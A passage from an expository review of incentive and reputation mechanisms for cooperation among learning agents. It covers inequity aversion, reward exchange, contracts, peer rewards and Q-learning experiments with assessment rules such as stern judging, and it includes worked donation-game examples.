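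Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs. For two agents, with r as Ana's payoff and r′ as Ben's, her reward is

r − α × max(r′ − r, 0) − β × max(r − r′, 0)

where α sets how much she dislikes being behind and β how much she dislikes being ahead. If Ben helps and Ana refuses, she is 4 ahead and gets 3 − 4β, compared with 2 for helping. She therefore prefers to help him once β is at least 1/4. If Ben refuses and she helps, she is 4 behind and gets −1 − 4α, so she still refuses. Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium however large the two weights are.

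In this game, α only makes helping less attractive. It is more useful when agents can punish each other because, as Willis and colleagues explain, an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to punish anyone who got ahead by being selfish.

The weights have to suit the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested inequity aversion with β = 0.05 on a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. In that game, an agent that refuses to help a helper gains 1 and ends up 3 ahead, so β would have to be at least 1/3 to offset that gain. The inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate, but this is stronger evidence against that setting of β than against inequity aversion.

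Neither kind of preference is ideal when Ben has a selfish reward. With a large enough θ, Ana helps him even though he always refuses, so he gets 3 every round and she gets −1. An inequity-averse Ana refuses if she expects him to refuse, which protects her but can leave both of them at 0. In a single round, any other built-in preference either makes Ana help someone who refuses, so others can exploit her, or lets two agents like her get stuck refusing each other.

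### Why potential-based shaping is not enough

Developers also add terms to the reward simply to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the developer gives every situation a number Φ, its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward at each step:

extra reward = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Suppose that "Ana has just helped" has a potential of 2 and every other situation has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, Ana gets an extra reward of 1.8 when she helps. If she doesn't help again on the next step, she leaves that situation and loses 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting and cancels the bonus. If she does help again, she only postpones the loss.

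Over a whole run, these extra rewards add up to −Φ(starting situation), which Ana cannot change. Every strategy's total shifts by the same amount, so the agents rank their strategies as before and the equilibria stay the same. If refusing was Ana's best choice without the shaping, it still is. In a game that ends, this holds only if the final situation has a potential of zero. Otherwise, the final situation's potential stays in Ana's total as a bonus.

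Developers like potential-based shaping because its hints can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. In a social dilemma, however, incentives have to change which behaviour is best. Shaping could still help alongside a reputation system that already makes cooperation an equilibrium, since giving good standing a higher potential might help learners find the cooperative equilibrium rather than universal refusal.

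### Payments between agents

Gifting adds an action that lets an agent give some of its own reward to another agent. This doesn't produce cooperation in a single round. If Ben promises Ana 2 units of reward for helping, he does better to keep them once she has helped, and she can predict this. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, cite a proof that gifting can't change a game's equilibria. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Jackson and Wilkie showed that even binding promises don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each side makes them on its own.

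*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduces a method, LIO, that takes advantage of the fact that the other agents are still learning. Each paying agent has an incentive function, which takes what the agent observes and what the others do, and returns a payment for each of them. The agent can't pay itself. It improves this function through learning on two levels:

1. The recipients play the game, collect its rewards plus the payments, and adjust their behaviour to earn more.
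2. The payer works out how slightly different payments would have changed that adjustment, and how the recipients' new behaviour would affect its own reward from the game. It then changes its incentive function in whichever direction raises that reward.

The second step multiplies the payment's effect on what the recipient learns by the effect of that learning on the payer's reward. An agent that treated paying as an ordinary action would learn mainly that each payment lowers its own reward.

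For example, suppose that Ana helps Ben half the time, that each act of help is worth 3 to him, and that c = 1. Each learning step changes the probability that she helps by 0.1 × (payment − c). If Ben pays nothing, the probability falls to 0.4. If he pays 2 each time she helps, it rises to 0.6. Her expected help in the next round is then worth 1.8 to him instead of 1.2, so he learns to pay.

This leaves out the cost of the payments. If Ben has to pay the 2 out of his own reward, he keeps only 0.6 × (3 − 2) = 0.6 in the next round, compared with 1.2 if he pays nothing. Paying is worthwhile only if he considers later rounds, when Ana helps almost every time and he keeps 1 a round instead of the nearly nothing he would get without paying. A payer that looks only one learning step ahead would stop paying too early.

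### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

In reward exchange, the agents agree in advance to pass fixed shares of their rewards to one another. Willis and colleagues let each of n agents keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. An agent's new reward is

r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the others' rewards)

With two agents, Ana bears a share s of the cost of helping and receives a share 1 − s of the benefit to Ben. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when (1 − s)b ≥ sc, or

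s ≤ b/(b + c) = 0.75.

At exactly 0.75 she is indifferent. If both agents keep 60%, the donation game becomes:

| | Ben helps | Ben does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps** | 2, 2 | 0.6, 1.4 |
| **Ana does not help** | 1.4, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

Helping is now dominant, and the agents needed no outside money. When both help, each passes on 0.8 and receives 0.8, so the transfers cancel out. Because helping is the best choice in each round by itself, the agents keep cooperating even if they know which round is last.

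Willis and colleagues call the largest share that agents can keep while still resolving the dilemma its self-interest level. A high level means that agents need only a small stake in each other's success. If each act of help benefits the other n − 1 agents equally, with b as the total benefit, the level is

b/[b + c(n − 1)].

Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agents a total benefit of 3, split equally. Agents keep a share of their own reward and give the rest to one another. The largest share they can keep without losing by cooperating falls from 0.75 in a group of two to 0.6 in a group of three and 0.25 in a group of ten. In a group of 101, everyone would have to give away about 97% of their reward. Each of the other 100 agents receives a benefit of only 0.03, so a cooperating agent gets very little back through her shares in their rewards, and she breaks even only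 if the others also bear nearly all of her cost.

Agents can often keep more of their reward by choosing whom they share it with. If they stand in a ring and each can help only one neighbour, each agent needs to pass only a quarter of its reward to the neighbour who can help it and can keep the rest, however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues call the largest share that agents can keep with such targeted sharing the general self-interest level. They give an algorithm for finding the right shares, but its running time roughly triples with each extra agent. On their laptop, it took 86 seconds for a game with 17 agents.

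These formulas assume that each agent makes one choice between helping and refusing. But many games consist of thousands of small steps, none of which is simply cooperative or selfish. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) extend the measure to such games by training learning agents. They first train the agents with no sharing, which tends to make them selfish, then lower s in steps and continue training. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward isn't statistically worse than the best total they measured. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because sharing has to undo the selfish behaviour they have already learned.

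This was tested in two games where seven agents pick apples. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in a patch once the agents have picked them all, and the estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, and the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29. Pooling all rewards and dividing them equally would mean a level of 1/7, or about 0.14, so the agents can keep about twice that share and still cooperate. The estimates are rough because they come from five training runs at each setting, and they also depend on how well the agents learn.

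### Contracts with enforceable transfers

A contract fixes the payments between agents before play begins. In the version Christoffersen and colleagues studied, one agent proposes a rule stating who pays whom for each combination of situation and actions. The payments always add up to zero, so the agents need no outside funding. If every agent accepts, the rule applies for the rest of the game. If any agent rejects it, they all play the original game. Agents under contract can still act as they like, but they can't avoid the payments.

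If Ana and Ben sign a contract that makes whoever refuses to help pay more than 1, helping becomes the dominant strategy for each of them. They have good reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 0 without it.

Contracts can also get agents to do tasks that none would agree to do unpaid. In Clean Up, a self-interested agent may sign a contract that pays it for each polluted square it cleans, but it would not sign one that only obliges it to clean the river while others eat the apples. The others gain enough apples from the cleaning to make paying worthwhile.

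Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every agent can see the full state of the game and agents can propose a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

Ben accepts any contract that gives him at least the 0 he would get without one. If Ana proposes the contract, she can keep everything above that, so she wants the total to be as large as possible. She proposes a payment of 1.5 for refusing to help, plus a signing fee of 2 from Ben to her. Both then help, and Ana ends up with 4 and Ben with 0. The outcome is efficient, but the proposer takes the entire gain. Christoffersen and colleagues note that this split doesn't matter for a fleet of robots coordinating their locations, but is clearly unfair in other settings.

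Whether contracts remove the bad equilibrium depends on how agents reach an agreement. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, agents propose contracts and vote on them, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If Ana expects Ben to reject the contract, her own answer makes no difference, so she may as well reject it too. It therefore remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and then refuse to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues mention other versions that rule out such wasteful outcomes but divide the gains unequally.

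A contract also has to be enforceable. Willis and colleagues list several ways to enforce one: legal contracts, smart contracts (programs that carry out the terms automatically when set conditions are met), and arrangements in which agents submit programs that can inspect one another before playing. They add that some parties keep their promises because they want to stay trustworthy. A weak reputation system therefore weakens any contract that relies on this motive.

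### Control, consent and funding

When agents have different owners, each owner decides whether to alter its own agent. Willis and colleagues object that it may not be rational for independent, self-interested agents to adopt intrinsic rewards.

Suppose Ana's owner changes her reward so that she always helps, while Ben's owner leaves Ben's reward unchanged. Over ten rounds, Ana's owner loses 10 and Ben's gains 30. If both owners change their agents' rewards, each gains 20, but either could gain 30 by leaving their own agent selfish. The owners now face the social dilemma their agents faced, so both leave their agents selfish and gain nothing.

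Giving Ben a share of Ana's earnings differs from making her care about him, because the share changes what Ben wants. Suppose only Ana makes a binding commitment to give him 40% of her payoff. Ben loses 1 by helping her but gets 40% of her 3, which is 1.2, so he helps. Ana still prefers not to help him, and she keeps 1.8 instead of getting nothing. Her owner profits from the commitment even though Ben's owner has promised nothing in return. But the commitment secures only half of the possible cooperation, because Ana has no stake in Ben's payoff.

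Agents won't always agree to exchange rewards. In the game of Chicken, each player wants to be selfish if the other cooperates, but would rather cooperate than have both be selfish. Willis and colleagues point out that an agent that expects its partner to give way has no reason to offer it any reward.

Unequal partners may also disagree about what is fair. In one example, one agent's payoffs are three times the other's. Without sharing, the two get 3 and 1. When sharing makes both cooperate, each can get 6, but the agent with the larger payoffs might reasonably argue that it should keep more.

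If no outsider will fund a bonus, a designer can fund it by charging the agents an equal levy. In a group of n, an agent who earns a bonus of k then pays k/n of it herself, so she gains only k(1 − 1/n). With two agents, the bonus therefore has to be more than 2 instead of more than 1. In a large group the difference is negligible. The arrangement works only if agents who refuse to help can't leave to avoid the levy.

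### When the amounts are wrong

A bonus slightly below c doesn't change a self-interested agent's best choice, and a bonus that is too large can cause waste. If a designer pays 2 for every act of help, agents will do favours that cost them 1.8 and are worth only 1 to the recipient, a net loss of 0.8 each time. They may also trade pointless favours to collect the money. Reward exchange avoids this because Ana's incentive depends on how much her help benefits the recipient. If each agent keeps half of its own reward, she helps exactly when b is at least c. If each keeps 75%, she helps only when b is at least three times c.

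The right amount can also change over time. Altmann and colleagues analyse MATE, a method in which agents exchange reward tokens of a fixed size. In the donation game, a token must be worth at least c for helping to be the best choice against any partner. If all the game's payoffs become ten times larger, the dilemma stays the same, but a token of 1 is no longer enough. The tokens also add to the total reward. With tokens of 1, two helpers get 4 each from a game that gives them 2 each, so the tokens can guide training but can't represent money.

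Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, in which agents exchange the differences between their rewards. If Ana helps and Ben repeatedly refuses, they end up with each other's payoffs, so she gets 3 and he gets −1. Reward exchange would do the same at s = 0. DRIVE adjusts automatically when the scale of rewards changes, and it transfers nothing when both agents help. But it depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could penalise innocent agents and undermine cooperation.

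### What a changed reward can do that a reputation can't

When the designer can set the reward correctly, cooperation no longer depends on the condition δqb ≥ c, so a fine works even when everyone knows which round is the last. Ana gains nothing by changing her name afterwards, because she has already paid. The designer only needs to be able to identify her until the fine is collected.

With a large enough bonus or fine, Ana helps even if she expects everyone else to refuse. Agents can therefore start cooperating before enough others act on reputations. This is an advantage for agents that learn by trial and error, since they often find the selfish equilibrium first.

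### Why agents would pay for rewards themselves

These incentives work only if somebody is willing to provide the rewards. When agents have to reward each other from their own resources, each would prefer to leave that to the others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Pal and Hilbe (2022), in *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, offer a solution in which agents reward those who help them because other agents learn whether they do.

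In the model, Ana first decides whether to help Ben. Ben can then spend g to give her a reward worth more than c. He can reward those who help, those who refuse, everyone or no one. With probability q, Ana knows his policy before she decides, and she can choose to help only if he rewards help. Otherwise, she helps or refuses by default.

Suppose that uninformed donors help. If Ben stops rewarding, he saves g but loses the help of every informed donor, which costs him qb on average. He therefore keeps rewarding when

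q > g/b.

This has the same form as Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity, q > c/b, with the cost of rewarding in place of the cost of helping. But Ben's reputation here depends on whether he rewards those who help him, not on whether he helps others.

Pal and Hilbe also simulated a population of 100 whose members tend to copy more successful strategies, with b = 4 and g = 1. Members quickly learned both to help and to reward when q was above the threshold of 1/4, but learned to do neither when it was below. Nobody helping and nobody rewarding is still an equilibrium above the threshold, but in the simulations the population moved away from it.

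In larger groups, the free-rider problem can return because members can leave the rewarding to others. Suppose each member of a group of four can pay 1 into a pool, which is then doubled and divided equally. A contributor gets 0.5 of her own money back, so contributing costs her 0.5. If each of the others rewards her with 0.2, she needs all three rewards to cover this cost, so a member who stops rewarding loses the others' contributions. If each reward is worth 0.4, two are enough, so one member can stop paying for rewards while everyone still contributes. More generous rewards therefore weaken each member's reason to provide them. In simulations with rewards of 0.4 and fairly frequent experimentation, Pal and Hilbe found that rewarders and free riders coexisted.

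Agents can also use rewards against cooperation. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (dos Santos and Peña, 2017) discusses reward funds that cooperators share only among themselves. Defectors can set up their own funds, which deter cooperation unless something else counteracts them. In Pal and Hilbe's model, rewards for refusing to help are never part of an equilibrium if giving them lowers the giver's payoff and agents meet at random. They can appear when rewarding also benefits the giver, or when agents mostly meet others with the same strategy, but only if policies are hard to observe.

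Pal and Hilbe add that agents reward whatever benefits them, even if it harms everyone else. Members of a criminal organisation, for example, reward one another for cooperating at society's expense.

### Comparing the two remedies

Reward incentives and reputation systems differ mainly in what they demand of the people who set them up:

| | Embedded reward incentive | Reputation system |
|---|---|---|
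| **What someone must control** | The agent's reward, or payments that it can't avoid | The record and the assessment rule, but not how partners respond |
| **Need for repetition** | None if the incentive is enforced; agents who fund rewards themselves may need a reputation for doing so | A later round must be likely enough that δqb ≥ c |
| **Need for identity** | Only long enough to pay or fine the agent | An identity that lasts between rounds and is costly to replace |
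| **Source of funds** | An outside payer or the agents themselves; a term used only in training needs no money | The benefits of later cooperation, plus the cost of keeping the record |
| **Number of equilibria** | One if helping is dominant; inequity aversion and some contract procedures also leave universal refusal | At least two when the condition holds, since universal refusal always remains |
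| **Typical failure** | Wrong amounts, nobody willing to pay, or rivals exploiting an altered agent | Errors, disagreement between observers, cheap new names, or partners who ignore the record |

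## Simulated learners that can see reputations

A reputation system can make helping worthwhile, but agents that learn by trial and error have to discover this from the game's payoffs while the other agents are learning too. In the early simulations, most agents ended up refusing to help.

### Ten learners and a good assessment rule

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave reputations to a group of ten Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation. After each action, the agent corrects its estimate:

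new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

The discount factor γ was 0.99 here. An agent usually took the action with the highest Q-value, but one time in ten it picked at random, in case its Q-value for another action was too low.

The agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode, for 10,000 episodes. Each agent saw its partner's label, 0 or 1, and chose whether to help. Helping reduced an agent's own reward by 1. A central rule, stern judging, then updated the labels. When the benefit of helping was 10, the agents reached only about 40% cooperation. When it was 5, they did barely better than agents in a control condition where everyone always had the same label. An evolutionary model with the same rule, in which agents copy others who do well, predicts about 70% cooperation at a benefit of 5.

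These payoffs easily meet the basic condition δqb ≥ c. With γ in place of δ and every reputation visible, a good reputation is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and c is 1. But universal refusal is also an equilibrium, and the learners usually ended up there. Anastassacos and colleagues give two reasons. Q-learning ignores how the other agents may change, so refusing looks better as long as they behave as they do now. Early behaviour is also too erratic to be much help in predicting what an agent will do later.

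### What a label means and who should get it

The agents were not told which label was good. The reverse of the usual convention, in which everyone helps partners labelled 0 and refuses partners labelled 1, works just as well. Under stern judging, both acts earn a 0, so everyone ends up with a 0 and receives help. An agent that refuses a partner labelled 0 gets a 1 and loses the next partner's help.

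Cooperation falls when some agents use one convention and the rest use the other. Each group helps its own members and refuses everyone else, so if the groups are the same size, about half of all requests for help fail.

Agents face another coordination problem if they have to assign the labels themselves, without a central rule. A label is informative only if different observers would give the same behaviour the same label, and agents get no reward for judging well.

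### Fixed agents and an introspective bonus

One of the two remedies Anastassacos and colleagues tried was to add agents that never learn and always help partners labelled 1 and refuse the others. With a benefit of 5, cooperation rose suddenly when these fixed agents made up 20% of the population, and the learners adopted the same rule.

Theory gives almost exactly this figure. If a share x of partners act on reputations, a good reputation is worth 4.95x here, which covers the cost of 1 once x reaches about 20%. The match is less precise than it looks, because the share can change only in steps of 10% in a group of ten. But Anastassacos and colleagues found the same proportion in populations of other sizes.

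The other remedy was an introspective bonus, which rewards an agent according to how well its behaviour would do against a copy of itself:

reward = (1 − w) × actual payoff + w × payoff against a copy

(The published formula has the two weights the other way round, but the reported results fit this version.) An agent that always helps loses c in the real encounter and gains b − c in the imagined one. It does better than an agent that always refuses when

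−(1 − w)c + w(b − c) > 0, or w > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, any w above 0.2 is enough for cooperation, even if no partner looks at a label. The bonus is therefore a built-in reward incentive. It changes what the agent maximises, so cooperation under it doesn't show that reputation alone would have been enough. The fixed agents don't change the learners' rewards, but somebody has to supply those agents.

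The bonus on its own raised cooperation to 75% at most. Almost 90% of the strategies the agents learned responded to labels, but the agents were sometimes split between the two conventions. Combining a w of 0.6 with 5% fixed agents brought cooperation to at least 90%.

All of these results depended on a central rule to assign the labels. When randomly chosen members of the population assigned them instead, the learners stopped cooperating. With fixed agents as half the population, cooperation among the rest reached only 30%, and adding the bonus raised it to 80%.

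This last group settled on image scoring about 75% of the time. That rule normally undermines itself, but it may have survived here because half the population had to refuse bad partners even when doing so lost them their own good standing.

### Learners in two groups

In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided the population into two groups. Agents could see a recipient's reputation and whether the recipient belonged to their own group, much as an Airbnb host sees a guest's rating and profile picture. The rule for assigning reputations could also treat encounters within a group differently from those between groups, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

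Only one agent acts in each of these encounters, so helping brings the donor an immediate loss and no gain. Smit and Santos therefore credit any benefit an agent receives to its most recent act as a donor. In the running example, an agent that helps and then receives help records −1 and +3 for the same act.

They first worked out which combinations of rules and strategies are stable, then let Q-learners play. Compared with what the stability analysis suggested, the learners cooperated less on average, and fewer of the assessment rules led them to cooperate fairly across the groups. When the benefit of helping was low, the learners needed some cooperative agents at the start, as did those in the 2021 experiments.

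The stability analysis also showed that if the majority group refuses to help, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a refusing minority doesn't have the same effect on the majority. The basic condition suggests why. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and the minority makes up 20% of the population. If the majority never helps, only a fifth of a minority agent's partners might reward a good reputation, so it is worth at most 0.6, which is less than c. If the minority never helps, a good reputation is still worth up to 2.4 to a majority agent, which is more than c.

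### Five hundred learners

In preliminary results from a three-page doctoral abstract, Chiva Gil reports that reputation can be much more effective with learning agents than these two studies suggest. He placed 500 Q-learners in a population where agents met at random and a central rule assigned reputations. Under stern judging and simple standing, the learners came to help partners in good standing and refuse the rest. Under image scoring, shunning and a rule that labelled everybody bad, they ended up refusing everyone.

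The simulations agree with the theory, since the rules that worked belong to the leading eight and the ones that failed don't. Under both successful rules, agents that discriminated by reputation competed with agents that always refused, and once there were enough discriminators, the whole population moved quickly towards cooperation. Stern judging needed fewer discriminators than simple standing.

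How the agents learned also affected whether they reached that point. Chiva Gil compared several versions of the algorithm under stern judging, with benefits between two and eight times the cost. Cooperation was more likely when the updates were partly random and when an agent made larger corrections to actions it had taken more often.

For example, suppose an agent collects 100 experiences of one action before updating its table, with a learning rate of 0.01. Averaging them and updating once moves its estimate 1% of the way to the new one, while applying them one after another moves it 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63% of the way. An agent that applies them one after another therefore quickly lowers its estimate of a common action that no longer earns rewards, such as refusing when partners have begun to punish refusals.

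Chiva Gil also stresses the state representation, the information that defines a learner's situation. His agents see their own reputation as well as their partner's. If Ana is such a learner and refuses a good partner, she has a bad reputation in her next situation. That situation has a low value, which lowers the Q-value of refusing.

A learner that sees only its partner's reputation misses this connection, because its next partner is equally likely to have a good reputation whatever the learner has just done. Anastassacos and colleagues write that each learner's situation is defined by its partner's reputation, but the strategies they list also depend on the learner's own. If the learners couldn't see their own reputation, its value would have been much harder to learn.

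### Caring about the future

The basic condition contains the chance that another round takes place, but a learner also has a discount factor γ, which sets how much it cares about that round. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out what γ has to be. If partners see a reputation with probability q, helping a good partner is the better choice when

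γqb > c.

This is the basic condition with γ in place of δ. Geng and colleagues prove that a pattern of behaviour is stable for Q-learners if each action in it is strictly better than the alternatives. Agents that start close to such a pattern return to it.

The discount factor γ is a setting of the learner, while the continuation probability δ is a property of its environment. If Ana discounts the future and may also drop out, helping is worthwhile to her only if δγqb > c. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, γ has to be above 0.46. A learner with γ = 0.4 would refuse to help even though helping would earn it more in total. A well-designed reputation system can therefore fail because a developer set γ too low.

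Geng and colleagues also simulated 100 Q-learners with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. The learners refused everyone at first, then learned to help partners in good standing. With that γ, any q above about 0.2 meets the condition, so q = 0.9 is well inside the predicted range. The simulation shows that learners can learn to cooperate there, but it doesn't test where the range ends.

This simulation used image scoring, and the agents had to refuse bad partners. Chiva Gil's learners failed under image scoring when they could choose how to treat bad partners, and in theory that choice is the source of the problem. Geng and colleagues also simulated each of the leading eight norms, and learners that started by refusing everyone could reach cooperation under all of them. When everyone can see every reputation, all eight are stable if γ > c/b.

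### Escaping from universal refusal

A learner that begins by refusing everyone is already at an equilibrium, so something has to disturb it before it starts helping. Geng and colleagues attribute this disturbance to chance. A learner updates its Q-values from a limited batch of experiences, and a few lucky encounters can make helping look better than it is. If several agents try helping at about the same time, helping does become better, and they keep doing it.

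Random variation in the updates shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so larger batches give more accurate estimates, but they can also leave learners stuck. The researchers illustrate this with a game where mutual help gives each player 4 and mutual refusal gives each player 1. If only one player helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both mutual help and mutual refusal are equilibria, as they are under a reputation system. By their approximation, each extra experience in the batch roughly halves the rate at which learners escape from mutual refusal.

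Learners can sometimes cooperate even when helping lowers their own payoff. Geng and colleagues show this in a donation game with no reputations and no memory, in which two identical learners rarely explore. Both start by helping. When one occasionally tries refusing, it gets a high reward because its partner is still helping, so eventually both switch to refusing. They then get nothing, and the Q-value of refusing falls quickly. The Q-value of helping barely changes during this time because they rarely help, so they soon switch back.

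The learners end up helping most of the time, although refusing is always the better choice. This can happen when the share of random actions is below 1 − √(c/b), or 42% in the running example. A simulation of reputation therefore needs a comparison in which the labels carry no information, like the one Anastassacos and colleagues ran.

### Tracing a reward back through a reputation

A Q-learning agent can learn whether an act was good only by trying it and observing what follows. The influence attribution problem makes this difficult, because an act's effects can return to the agent along many paths. If Ana helps Ben, his signal about her affects how much Carla gives her. Carla's gift then affects Carla's reputation and so how others treat Carla, and some of those others will later meet Ana.

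Lin and colleagues address this with the reciprocity gradient, which calculates the effect instead of estimating it from rewards alone. If Ana gives Ben slightly more, the shortest path back to her changes her reward at the rate

b × (effect of her reputation on Carla's gift) × (effect of Ben's signal on her reputation) × (effect of her gift on Ben's signal) − c.

If b = 3, c = 1 and each of the three effects is 0.8, an agent who gives one more unit gains 3 × 0.8³ − 1, or about 0.54. If each effect is only 0.6, she loses about 0.35. The full calculation adds up every path, including those that pass through several other agents.

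Ana can't see the rules that Ben and Carla follow, so she has to model them:

1. She plays a batch of real games and records how the others acted and which signals they sent.
2. She fits a model of each agent's giving and another of its signals, using only what she could observe.
3. She replays the recorded sequence of meetings with the models in place of the real agents, and calculates how small changes in her behaviour would affect her total reward.
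4. She changes her behaviour in the direction that raises it, repeats this several times, then returns to the real games for new data.

The learner also chooses the signals it sends about others. In the hardest test, it faced one agent that never gives and a second that gives more when both its own reputation and its partner's are good. To get the second agent to give more, the learner had to earn a good reputation and use its signals to raise that agent's reputation. It reached 99% of the reward in the researchers' full-cooperation reference, the same as when it had direct access to the other agents' rules. TD3, a standard learning method, and LR2, which builds reputation into the reward, both ended up giving almost nothing.

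When each pair could meet only once, the result fell from 99% to 79%, so part of the learner's success had come from meeting the same partners again. The learner also sent the same signal about everyone, though its choice of whom to help still depended on reputation. In a separate test, where the other agents followed stern judging, the learner's result stayed at 93–95% in populations of up to 30.

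In all of these tests, a single learner faced agents whose rules never changed, so its models of them stayed accurate. It also didn't have to help start cooperation, because some of those agents already responded to reputation. The results show that an agent can learn to fit into a working reputation system without any extra reward, but not that a population of such learners would create one.

### Learning the assessment rule as well

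Song and colleagues gave their agents the harder task of simultaneously learning how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. Agents using their method, COOPER, start by giving everyone a score of 0 and learn to revise these scores using gossip and their own encounters.

During training, the part of the agent that chooses actions uses the partner's score from after the encounter. The reward can therefore correct both how the agent scores partners and how it acts on those scores, so its scoring changes in whatever direction would have earned it more reward. When COOPER agents join a population with existing rules, training also pulls their scores towards their neighbours' average. Training omits this step when all the agents learn from scratch.

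The first tests put one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine refused to help anyone with a score of 0.5 or less. Every score began at 0, so the nine would never have helped each other on their own. Each act of help raised the helper's score with its partner by 0.25, so an agent had to help a partner three times to pass the threshold, or fewer if gossip also raised its score. The COOPER agent learned to give this initial help. When it had many connections, its good reputation spread and the others began helping each other too.

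In a mixed population, the agent learned to help agents that took its reputation into account, and it helped unconditional cooperators slightly less often. Unconditional cooperators would have kept helping it even if it had always refused them, but other agents would have learned of the refusals.

Song and colleagues then let populations made up entirely of COOPER agents learn from scratch in networks where a few agents have many connections and most have few. They set b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. The benefit is only 1.67 times the cost, so the basic condition requires δq to be at least 0.6.

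| Population | Share of encounters with cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all scores start at 0 | 0.73 |
| 30 agents, all scores start at 0 | 0.40 |
| 60 agents, all scores start at 0 | 0.34 |
| 10 agents, all scores start at −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 agents, scores start at random | 0.48 |
| 10 agents, all scores start at 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 agents that can manipulate the scores they share | 0.47 |

COOPER did better than both LR2 and PPO, a standard method that treated reputations as ordinary observations. Larger populations did worse with the same number of training steps, and Song and colleagues suggest that this was because gossip took longer to spread. Removing the gossip component reduced cooperation substantially, and removing the component that uses an agent's own encounters kept it from emerging. Each pair met about five times per episode, so direct reciprocity may explain some of the cooperation.

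An odd rule emerged in fully connected networks. An agent lowers its partner's score by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners with scores above −0.3 and refuses those below −0.6. Two such agents help each other in one encounter and refuse in the next, so their earnings alternate between 0.2 and 0 and average half of what they would earn by always helping.

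Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium because an agent gains nothing by refusing once when it should have helped. It gets 0.5 and then −0.3, for the same total of 0.2. But they check only a single lapse. By their own simplified account of the rule, a partner's score depends on what the scorer did, not the partner. An agent that always refuses still gets help every other time, earning 0.5 and 0 in turn. Such a score doesn't deter refusal, so the agents weren't cooperating to protect their reputations in the way the theory describes.

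### Whether reputation or the learning method was at fault

The poor 2021 results seem to come mostly from the learning method, because the payoffs easily met the basic condition and the assessment rule was one of the best available. Both Chiva Gil and Geng et al. later got Q-learners to cooperate without fixed agents or an added reward. The most direct evidence, though preliminary, is Chiva Gil's comparison, in which cooperation varied with the algorithm while the assessment rule stayed the same.

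Reputation is partly responsible when learners get stuck, which can happen only because it leaves universal refusal as an equilibrium. The assessment rule also matters. If agents are free to help partners with bad reputations, image scoring is unstable under any learning algorithm.

There is much less reason to blame the learning method when agents have to invent the assessment rule themselves. In 2021, agents managed this only when half the population was fixed and the learners received a bonus. COOPER needs neither, but cooperation falls in larger populations and the one rule examined in detail doesn't penalise refusal. So far, learners have used reputations most convincingly when they were given a good rule for assigning them.

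## Simulated learners with social incentives in their reward

Learners that can see reputations may still settle on refusing to cooperate with anyone. Some researchers have therefore added a social incentive to the learners' reward, and a few have tried both reputations and social incentives on the same kind of agent in the same game.

### Both remedies in one game

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which two agents each hold 4 coins and decide whether to put them into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and splits it equally between the agents, regardless of who contributed. An agent that contributes gives up 4 coins, and each agent receives 2f coins from that contribution.

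At f = 1.5, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so the game is the running example with 4 added to every payoff. If f is below 1, the pot shrinks and contributing lowers the pair's total payoff. If f is above 2, contributing raises the agent's own payoff, so there is no dilemma.

Each training session paired two of ten agents at random for 200 rounds, with f between 0.5 and 3.5. The agents were deep Q-networks, which can handle any value of f because they estimate Q-values with a neural network rather than a table. In the reputation condition, agents saw their partner's label. A central rule assigned labels by stern judging but left them unchanged when f was below 1, since agents should not have to contribute when the pot would shrink. In the reward condition, 90% of the reward was the introspective bonus from the 2021 experiments, which is the payoff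 an agent would get against a copy of itself.

When the agents knew f, they had little need for reputation or the bonus. At f = 1.5 they contributed 78% of the time without either, although refusing always pays better. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may not reach an equilibrium, or that habits learned in the many games with f above 2 may have carried over. Reputation raised cooperation further, while the bonus made no difference.

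Table-based Q-learners gave a clearer result. At f = 1.5, they refused to contribute when they had neither reputation nor the bonus, cooperated reliably with reputation, and contributed only about half the time with the bonus. The bonus makes contributing better by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 a round whatever the partner does, so the agents that received it failed to learn to contribute reliably even though doing so was in their interest.

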